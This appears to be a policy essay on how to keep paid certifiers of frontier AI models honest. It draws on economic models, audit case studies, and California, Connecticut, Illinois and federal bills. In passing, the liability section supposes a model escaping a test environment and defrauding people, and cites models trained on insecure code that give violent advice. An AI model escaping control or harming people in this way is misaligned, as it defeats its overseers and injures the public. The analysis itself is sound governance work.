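When a certified pressure cooker bursts, people soon ask who tested it, but an unforeseen harm may go unnoticed for years because nobody is looking for it. Meanwhile, the certifier keeps earning. If exposure comes only after ten years, the business the certifier still has to lose is worth about $3.1 million in today's money. A 5% chance of exposure would then deter only false passes worth up to about $157,000 to the certifier.

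When an unanticipated harm appears, the certifier can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and often that will be true. Outsiders can't easily tell a certifier that searched hard and missed something from one that barely searched. If customers therefore forgive both or abandon both, the certifier that paid for a careful search does no better than the careless one.

A certifier is more likely to be tempted to save money by not looking for new hazards than to take a bribe, since a developer can hardly bribe it to hide a hazard that neither of them has thought of. The same condition applies, but the gain is now the money the certifier saves by skipping the search. Brundage and colleagues expect even a level 2 audit to cost $1 million or more, so a serious search for new hazards could easily cost more than $157,000. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) mentions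 a similar case. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or "mad cow disease". People mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, and the meat producers had known that its testing was sloppy.

The threat of lawsuits could give certifiers another reason to be careful, but the FRONTIER Act would remove most of it. If a model caused a catastrophe, the licensed IVO that had assessed it would be immune from suit unless a plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An IVO that was merely careless would risk only its reputation and its license.

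### What economic models predict

Strausz asks when a certifier's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it honest. In his model, products vary in quality from 0 to 1, buyers can't see the quality, and a certifier can test a product at cost *k* and charge a price *p*. The maker of a poor product can sell it uncertified for *p*, so it would pay up to 1 − *p* to have the product certified as perfect. Only a fraction *λ* of a bribe benefits the certifier, because bribes often take an inefficient form. (Strausz's example is the lucrative extra work that the accounting firm Andersen allegedly received from the energy company Enron.) Rearranged, his condition for honesty is

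*λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ *δ*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *k*)/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the most that a bribe can be worth to the certifier. The right side is the value of its future business, since a fraction 1 − 2*p* of makers buy an honest certificate and each brings a profit of *p* − *k*. This is the simple condition above with a 100% chance of exposure, because Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a product's true quality by using it. That assumption is reasonable for many consumer products but fails for unforeseen harms.

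Two of his results are awkward for supporters of competition among certifiers. Honest certification needs high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, because a higher price also reduces what a cheat would gain by bribing. It also works best with a single certifier, because that certifier risks losing the whole market's future business. If ten certifiers shared the $1 million profit equally, each would have future business worth $900,000, and a 50% chance of exposure would deter false passes worth up to $450,000 instead of $4.5 million.

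Competition looks better in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), where the certifier chooses how much of what it learns to reveal. In a class of cases, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, while competition can lead to full disclosure. Letting sellers choose what information to provide doesn't help, since *Test Design and Minimum Standards* finds that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate.

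*Opacity and Honest Certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that a certifier that reveals less precise information, as with a pass/fail certificate, can be harder to corrupt because vaguer certificates limit the possible bribes. But for unforeseen harms, this protection isn't worth losing information about the certifier's doubts, which a bare pass leaves out. A law can specify what a report must contain, as the FRONTIER Act does, so that the choice isn't left to the certifier or the developer.

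### Car inspections in New York

The clearest evidence on competition among certifiers comes from vehicle emissions testing. New York State requires regular tests and licenses private businesses to perform them at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The test fee was small compared with the repair work a loyal customer might bring, which came to more than $2,200 a year for one common model. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

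Overall, 93% of cars passed. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a station's pass rate rose by just under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means each additional competitor led stations to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect continued up to about the sixth competitor.

Several details suggest that competition made stations more lenient because they feared losing customers, although this was not an experiment. Competition had no effect on leniency at stations that inspected only their own organization's vehicles. It had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. The effect was strongest at new stations, which had few regular customers.

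Inspectors read the results from the car's own computer, and they could cheat by clearing its memory of faults shortly before the test. The rules made this easier with cars from 1996 to 2000 than with newer ones. Competition made inspectors more lenient toward the older cars but had almost no effect on their leniency toward the newer ones. A strict test therefore gave some protection against the conflict of interest, because it left inspectors less room to be lenient. A search for unlisted hazards can't have a test this strict, because the certifier has to judge what to look for and when to stop, and a lenient judgment would be very hard to prove.

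Prices were fixed in New York, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. AI certifiers could compete on price, but a developer looking for an easy pass would probably welcome a low price too.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

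This doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, since the agencies could have made honest mistakes. Their models relied heavily on data from years when house prices were rising and gave too little weight to a nationwide fall. But two studies cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that the fees mattered. In one, a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, which found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond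 market.

The two explanations are compatible. An agency that had insisted on modeling a nationwide fall in house prices would have given lower ratings and lost business to its rivals. When clients pay for favorable results, examiners have little reason to question the assumptions behind them. The agencies had long-established reputations and few competitors, so by Strausz's reasoning they should have been unusually honest.

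### The dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a large German certification company, had declared the dam stable the previous September.

According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale replaced the engineering company Tractebel with TÜV SÜD after Tractebel declined to declare the dam stable in 2018. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale over what it had told investors, and also accused the company of removing auditors who threatened its ability to obtain declarations of stability. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. It has denied knowing that a collapse was imminent.

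TÜV SÜD's engineers knew that the wet waste might suddenly behave like a liquid. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against this, meaning the dam was only 9% stronger than it needed to be. Engineers generally recommended at least 1.3, but Brazil's national standard left the minimum for this calculation to the engineer's judgment, and TÜV SÜD's engineers decided 1.09 was enough. Months earlier, one of them had written in an email that Vale would press them to sign even if the dam did not pass.

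The danger was well known, and a dam that Vale co-owned had collapsed in 2015, killing 19 people. Brumadinho is still relevant to unforeseen harms because the part of the standard that failed was the part that depended on judgment. TÜV SÜD had far more to lose than to gain from one Brazilian contract. But the engineers who had to sign worked in an office that depended on Vale, a powerful client, much more than the parent company did, and so did their careers.

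### An experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often too little to cover the cost of the measurements.

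Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants and left about half under the old system. The others got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying.
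- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings closely matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the repeat measurements placed 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

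Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

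The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a levy. It lasted only two years, and in a longer one the people repeating the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

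A bigger limitation for unforeseen harms is that the experiment only shows how to get honest reports on pollutants chosen in advance. Auditors and checkers measured the same list of pollutants, so checkers could catch a false reading by taking a second one. If a plant had been releasing a dangerous chemical that wasn't on the list, an auditor could have ignored it and still earned the full bonus.

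### Weighing the remedies

Random assignment prevents clients from leaving a strict certifier for a lenient one, so certifiers gain nothing from being known as lenient. In the example of an IVO with five equal clients, it removes the $1.8 million incentive to give a false pass. But it requires a pool of qualified certifiers, and frontier AI may have only a handful. Assignments would also have to last several years, because a new team needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who must learn a client's books. Random assignment also faces political opposition. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law required a study first, and the SEC never set up the system.

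A common fund collects money from all developers and pays certifiers at rates that no single developer can change. It does more to address unforeseen harms than any other remedy here, because it can pay for searches that no client would buy. It could also pay bonuses for discovering new hazards. But somebody has to set the budget, and developers would lobby to keep it small. A flat fee also rewards a certifier for doing as little as possible, so Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have changed much in Gujarat without the repeat measurements.

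Rotation, where a certifier has to leave a client after a fixed term, makes each client less valuable to the certifier. If the IVO with five clients had only two years left with one of them, losing it would cost about $340,000 instead of $1.8 million. A new certifier may also notice something the last one had stopped seeing, which helps with unlisted hazards. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the plant also chose the next auditor. Rotation also loses the certifier's knowledge of the developer's systems just as it is getting good at spotting anything odd. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it.

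Re-checks directly increase the chance of exposure. They are straightforward when a second examiner can repeat a test and compare the results. To re-check a search for unlisted hazards, the second examiner would have to do its own search without seeing the first report. If it finds something serious that the first certifier missed, the miss may be bad luck, but five such misses would not be. Hiding flaws for certifiers to find, as Kolt suggests for bounty schemes, would be cheaper. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

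Cooling-off periods are meant to keep jobs from acting as bribes. A certifier's employee who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who worked there last year may be judging their own decisions or those of friends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These matter more in frontier AI than in most industries, because the same small group of specialists moves between developers and their examiners. But the lost expertise is also harder to replace, since people who have recently worked at a developer know best where its problems are likely to be. It might be enough to keep former employees off audits of their old company for a year or two while letting them audit others.

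None of these remedies would do much alone. Assigned certifiers can still be lazy if nobody checks them, and the bonus for accuracy in Gujarat required repeat measurements. A government starting with two remedies would probably do best with a common fund and re-checks. Neither needs many certifiers, and the fund can pay for a search while the re-checks show whether it was done well.

### What AI laws and bills require

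The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, would still have developers pay their auditors, but with some limits. For the yearly compliance audit, a developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make payment depend on the result. To get a license, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to report its funding sources. The bill doesn't explain how an IVO can be independent of an industry that pays its fees. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

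Of the five remedies, the bill's sections on auditors and IVOs include a form of re-check, but no random assignment, common fund, rotation or cooling-off period. The official in charge could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. This could be valuable, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, and the original IVO would have an incentive to confirm its own finding. The official could perhaps add cooling-off periods through the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires the government to write. Congress could create a common fund by extending the registration fee that developers would pay the government.

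The IVO must send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it softened before the government sees it. This rule may help as much as the ban on payment by results. Letting the developer reply to a draft first, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, is fairer, but it lets a paying client apply pressure in private. Sending the draft to the government as well would allow corrections and leave a record of what changed.

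Europe's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for the auditors of large online platforms. An auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the year after. It may audit the same platform for as long as ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, which is the platform's main source of influence over it.

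Brundage and colleagues propose changes that go further than the American and European rules but stop short of a full reform. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want contracts to include standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organizations that might be hired as auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so the limits they propose could apply to their own employers.

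### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of IVOs think licensing and competition can control the conflict of interest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasizes that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities, and that developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. A separate certifier can still depend on its client's money, as TÜV SÜD did on Vale's, but there are good reasons to give developers some choice.

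One reason to let developers choose their certifier is trust, because the certifier will see their secrets. METR's unusually deep access at Anthropic came by invitation. A developer forced to admit a certifier it considers incompetent would probably provide only what the law required, and the informal conversations in which engineers mention strange behavior might never happen. For unlisted hazards, losing that cooperation could do more harm than the conflict of interest.

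Developers who can choose their certifier can also pick one suited to the work. One certifier may be best at biological risks and another at AI agents, and random assignment wouldn't account for this. Certifiers that have to win clients also have some reason to develop better methods, while one assigned clients by lottery could use the same tests for years. Developers may even choose a strict certifier to impress cautious customers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, although this clearly wasn't enough to keep auditors there honest.

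Whoever assigns certifiers gains power over developers. An administration could send the harshest certifiers to a company it disliked and the most lenient to companies it favored. Random assignment would prevent this, but matching certifiers to developers by expertise would leave officials room for favoritism.

These arguments support giving developers a say in who examines them, but not control over payment or the freedom to dismiss a certifier. A developer could choose from a list of qualified certifiers, or reject one or two candidates with reasons, and then keep its certifier for a fixed term while a common fund paid the fees. Only a public body could end the contract early. For the few developers whose models might cause irreversible harm, that body could also assign a second certifier to examine the models independently. The developer would then have one certifier it trusted with its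 secrets, and that certifier would know that another, which the developer hadn't chosen, was looking for anything it missed.

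## Giving developers a reason to be certified

A certifier that developers can't fire or underpay will probably be strict, so developers have little reason to hire one. Unless the law requires them to, they need some benefit that makes up for the expense and intrusion. In other industries, companies have accepted outside checks to improve their reputation, satisfy customers, limit lawsuits or get insurance. These incentives work best for harms that people already worry about, and some of them leave a company worse off if it discovers a new one.

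### A privacy seal for untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, a website could pay an organization called TRUSTe for a seal to show visitors that it respected their privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) checked sites with and without the seal against the results of automated tests for spam, spyware and similar abuses. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

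Adverse selection, the explanation in the title, means that untrustworthy companies had the strongest reason to apply. A well-known shop gained little from the seal, while a site with dubious habits could use it to gain trust it hadn't earned, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

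Frontier developers are already famous, so a seal would help them less than it would help an obscure rival with a weak safety team. They still care about their reputations. Anthropic, for example, let METR's evaluators study its internal data although it had no legal duty to do so. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, and they can't easily see that a developer searched hard for an unlisted hazard and found nothing. If the developer does find something, it may look worse than a competitor that never searched.

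### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Companies have a reason to police one another when one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation. American chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a program of hazard assessments and emergency plans, a few years after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people. Their trade association made the program a condition of membership but did not expel companies that neglected it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996 and found no sign that the program had made members improve faster. If anything, they improved more slowly than other companies.

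The nuclear industry's program had much stronger sanctions behind it. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and grades what they find. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how INPO's president announced the grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, which embarrassed badly run companies in front of their peers. INPO could also draw on two harder sanctions. The utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required its customers to belong to INPO and considered the grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public agency, could close a plant.

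Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the NRC. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. While the plant was still closed, INPO's president told the utility's board that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the utility's two top executives soon left.

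Even with these sanctions, INPO's regular inspections missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The industry knew that boric acid corrodes steel but hadn't expected so much damage in that place. The workers found the hole during checks the NRC had demanded for a different problem, cracked nozzles.

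An INPO for AI would have more trouble arranging peer inspections than the original did. Most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and would be very reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their training clusters.

### What customers ask for

A business that buys an AI agent can require a certificate in the contract, much as many retailers refuse to stock uncertified appliances. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that more start-ups are offering AI insurance because business customers struggle to judge the risks of an unproven product from a young company. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell large-scale automation to corporations, especially in regulated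 industries. He thinks a certificate with some government backing might matter more to these developers than an ordinary fine. Governments are also large customers and could ask for certificates when they buy AI.

Customers will mostly press developers about harm to themselves. A bank will ask whether an AI agent leaks account data or sends money to the wrong place. It has less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to make a poison, because the victims would be other people. It can't ask about a danger that neither side has thought of, though it could insist on a certificate whose standard includes an open-ended search for dangers. Customers also have limited bargaining power. A shop can replace an uncertified cooker with another brand, but a company that needs one of the most capable models has only a few suppliers, and might choose an uncertified model over a worse one.

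### Ball's exchange

Ball's voluntary scheme would protect certified developers from lawsuits in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over users' misuse. Developers would probably value this protection more than a seal. Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity supply. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't recover it from the phone company, because the uses and misuses of a telephone are too varied for the company to answer for them all.

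AI is a harder case, in his view, because courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the finder, if he sells the water, should have to pay for everything that anyone does with it from then on. This is compatible with the worry that too little about AI risk is foreseeable, because a developer can foresee that people will use its model for fraud without being able to describe the fraud.

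Ball also has practical complaints about lawsuits. Most end in dismissal or settlement, so no court establishes what happened. Lawyers tend to pursue the defendant with the most money, who may not be the one most at fault. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. And a single bad ruling by a judge or jury with no knowledge of AI could slow American developers in their competition with China.

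A developer loses Ball's shield if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The shield doesn't cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people. Ball would consider weaker versions. Full protection could apply only to incidents below a threshold, say $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have no protection, or only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which means the court assumes it was careful unless the other side proves otherwise. A presumption could also replace the shield and apply to all tort claims, though he thinks some developers would then decline to take part.

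Because the liability protection covers only misuse, the developer would remain liable for some of the strangest unforeseen failures and would still have a reason to look for them. For example, a customer who asks a harmless question and gets violent advice, as happened with the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, hasn't misused the model. Courts would have trouble with cases in between, such as an agent that receives a slightly dishonest instruction and does something far worse than its user intended.

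### What a certificate is worth to a developer

Suppose certification costs *C* a year. The developer thinks there is a chance *p* each year that it will have to pay damages *L*, and certification would remove a fraction *r* of that expected cost. Certification pays if

*C* < *r* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose a certificate costs $5 million and halves a 2% yearly chance of $1 billion in damages. It is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $10 million, so a sensible developer would buy it. The developer would keep buying such certificates until it thought the yearly chance was below 1%.

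But *p* is the developer's own estimate, and for a harm it has never imagined, the estimate will be close to zero. If it puts the chance at one in 100,000, the certificate is worth $5,000. No plausible discount on legal risk will persuade a company to pay millions for protection against a harm it considers so unlikely. Certification against known risks therefore has to fund the search for unanticipated ones. A developer that wants protection against lawsuits over cyberattacks might accept a standard that also requires the certifier to search for unanticipated risks, but only if nobody offers the same protection without the search.

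The word "remove" is also ambiguous. A certificate could halve the chance of a disaster, or it could halve the chance that the developer pays for one. Either is worth $10 million to the developer, but the public benefits only from the first, because in the second case the victims bear the loss. A legal shield automatically makes the developer less likely to pay, but whether certification makes a disaster less likely depends on how good the certifier is.

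Lawsuits give developers too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, even without a liability shield. Trout points out that a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible. If a developer that could pay at most $20 billion had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss to society would be $500 million a year, but the developer's share would be only $20 million. Halving the chance of disaster would save society $250 million a year, but the developer, which would have to do the work, would save only $10 million.

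Negligence law weakens the incentive further, because a developer that can call a harm unforeseeable doesn't need a liability shield and may gain from not knowing about the danger. Trout proposes no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, which would make developers pay even if they hadn't been careless. Developers would probably still underestimate the chance of a disaster no one had imagined, but they could no longer avoid liability by arguing that it was unforeseeable.

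### The victims' side

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 with a much broader shield than Ball's. If a certifier had approved an AI model or application, the defendant in a suit over injury or property damage would have had a complete defense unless its misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of this version, called the shield "near total immunity". It noted that the shield would cover businesses that used a certified product as well as the developer, and that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

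The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The state could withdraw the certifier's authority, but this would not compensate anyone. Families would also have had difficulty suing if a certified chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide. A coalition of consumer and children's groups imagined an armed drone accidentally shooting down an airliner. The developer would have kept its defense even if the attorney general was already acting against the certifier.

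The analysis also identified a perverse incentive not to look for unforeseen harms. Since only intentional misconduct would lead to liability, a business that used a certified product would do better not to investigate its dangers, because anything it learned might later serve as evidence of intent. Developers would also have little financial reason to watch for new risks once their products were certified. This is a serious objection, since a certificate reflects what the certifier knew when issuing it, and the company using the product every day is often the first to notice something odd.

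Ball can fairly reply that victims do badly under the present system. But his outline contains no fund to replace the lawsuits it rules out, unlike the vaccine scheme he cites as more efficient. A victim could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Victims would be much better off if developers had to finance a compensation fund in return for the shield. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and a shield without a fund seems a good example.

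### How California's shield disappeared

At the committee hearing in April 2025, the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, unless it saw admissible evidence to the contrary. Businesses that merely used the product would get no protection.

A presumption of care that contrary evidence can defeat gives developers little extra protection, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the rule was unnecessary because developers could already cite compliance with a certifier's good standards as evidence of care, and that victims should be free to challenge poor standards.

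In October 2025 Fathom's Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that a refined version of SB 813 would offer a different type of legal protection. By January 2026 the bill's main provisions included no legal protection, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, although AI Frontiers counted it among the session's failures. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This creates neither a shield nor a presumption, and it comes close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. It may also help plaintiffs,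 for example if a developer ignored an auditor's warning of a danger.

The law doesn't require developers to hire a designated auditor, which it calls an IVO. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify, and must state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. This disclaimer is honest, but it makes the certificate less valuable as advertising. The only new reason the law gives a California developer to seek certification is a slightly better document to show a judge.

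The loss of the liability shield is good for victims and probably for the discovery of new harms, because developers still have to fear lawsuits. But without the shield, it is unclear whether any frontier developer will volunteer for certification. Developers that already invite evaluators in will find it easy to volunteer, but the law gives the others no incentive to do so.

### Connecticut's pilot

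Connecticut kept a modest legal reward. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes the state's program as a four-year pilot. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will check AI products against the state's goals for reducing risk and preventing harm. Taking part is voluntary. According to Fathom, which campaigned for the program, a company that passes gets a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" if somebody sues it. That means the company can use its certificate in court to help show that it was careful, but the suit can still go ahead.

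The legislature passed the pilot twice in the spring of 2026. The first version was due to begin on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. A second act replaced it with "substantially similar provisions" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results and recommend whether to make the program permanent and whether to recognize other states' certificates.

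The evaluation could be the most useful part of the program. Because certification is voluntary, evaluators should be able to compare companies that apply with those that don't, and see whether the seal attracts careful companies or, as TRUSTe's did, less trustworthy ones. They could also count how many of the problems IVOs report were missing from the state's goals. If that number is close to zero after four years, the program will at best have checked for known risks.

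A small state may not have enough to offer the largest developers, though. Help with evidence in Connecticut's courts does little for a company that faces most of its lawsuits elsewhere. The most likely applicants are smaller companies that sell AI products to cautious customers, so the pilot may reveal more about chatbots and hiring tools than about frontier models.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

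Illinois requires audits rather than offering developers an incentive to seek them. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it is the first state law to require outside audits of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

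A legal duty solves adverse selection because careful and careless developers alike must take part. It also removes the need to persuade developers that an unimagined danger is likely. But SB 315 makes developers buy only a narrow audit. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on these frameworks and recommends ways to comply better. Neither this audit nor the yearly one in the federal FRONTIER Act requires anyone to look for what the framework misses.

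The audit's review of internal controls is more promising. The auditor must assess these controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power. An auditor might find, for example, that a safety chief can't delay a release, which is a weakness that would matter for almost any hazard, listed or not.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs up to $1 million and a repeat up to $3 million. A moderately thorough audit could cost as much as the first fine, so a developer would lose little money by skipping it. Most will presumably comply anyway, because openly defying a safety law would embarrass them, but they may be tempted to buy the cheapest audit that qualifies.

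Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, but they may first remove trade secrets and material that affects security. They also send the redacted version to the state. Developers must keep the original, but the law gives no state agency an explicit right to see it. If an auditor described a strange new ability in a model, the developer could plausibly claim that the description was a trade secret or a danger to the public, and the state might never read it.

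California has repeatedly considered similar duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills that included mandatory audits, among them an earlier version of the state's main law on frontier AI, and reports that none of the audit requirements had become law by July 2026. Industry groups objected that AI auditing had no settled standards and hardly any qualified auditors. This objection is partly circular, since few people will train as auditors until somebody is required to hire them.

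Anthropic's position has moved a long way toward compulsory testing. In 2024 it wanted outside testing to develop gradually through experiments. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a power to block or reverse releases, as with aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Loss of control is broad enough to cover many unanticipated risks, but harms outside the four categories, such as slow damage to users' mental health, would need a separate rule.

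### New York City's ignored audit law

A duty works only if someone can tell who has broken it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. For instance, if it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

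In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

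Employers also had reason to skip the audit. The fine for a first violation was at most $500, while an audit cost money and a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The state comptroller's review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city's consumer agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same companies.

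Illinois has avoided the worst of this. Its law covers only a few well-known developers, determined by revenue and computing power, so a missing report will be obvious. But what an audit must contain matters as much as who needs one. An employer that fully complied with Local Law 144 would learn its ratios for sex and race but nothing about age or disability, because the required calculation leaves them out. Its tool could reject every applicant with a stammer, and the audit would still comply with the law.

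### Insurance as a rival to certification

AI Frontiers would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because insurers would risk their own money. A certifier that earns $1 million a year might lose $9 million of future business if it wrongly passed a developer, while an insurer that sold the developer $1 billion of cover could lose up to $1 billion.

Trout makes the fullest case for insurers as private regulators. (He works for the insurance start-up behind AIUC-1, but did the research before he joined.) Insurers want fewer claims, so they inspect customers, charge risky ones more and pay for safety research. They can also correct developers' underinvestment in safety research, which certification doesn't address. Each developer underinvests because its competitors share the benefit, but an insurer that covers several developers gains whenever any of them becomes safer. His best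 historical example is factory work. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for injuries to workers regardless of fault. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though this was presumably due in part to better machinery.

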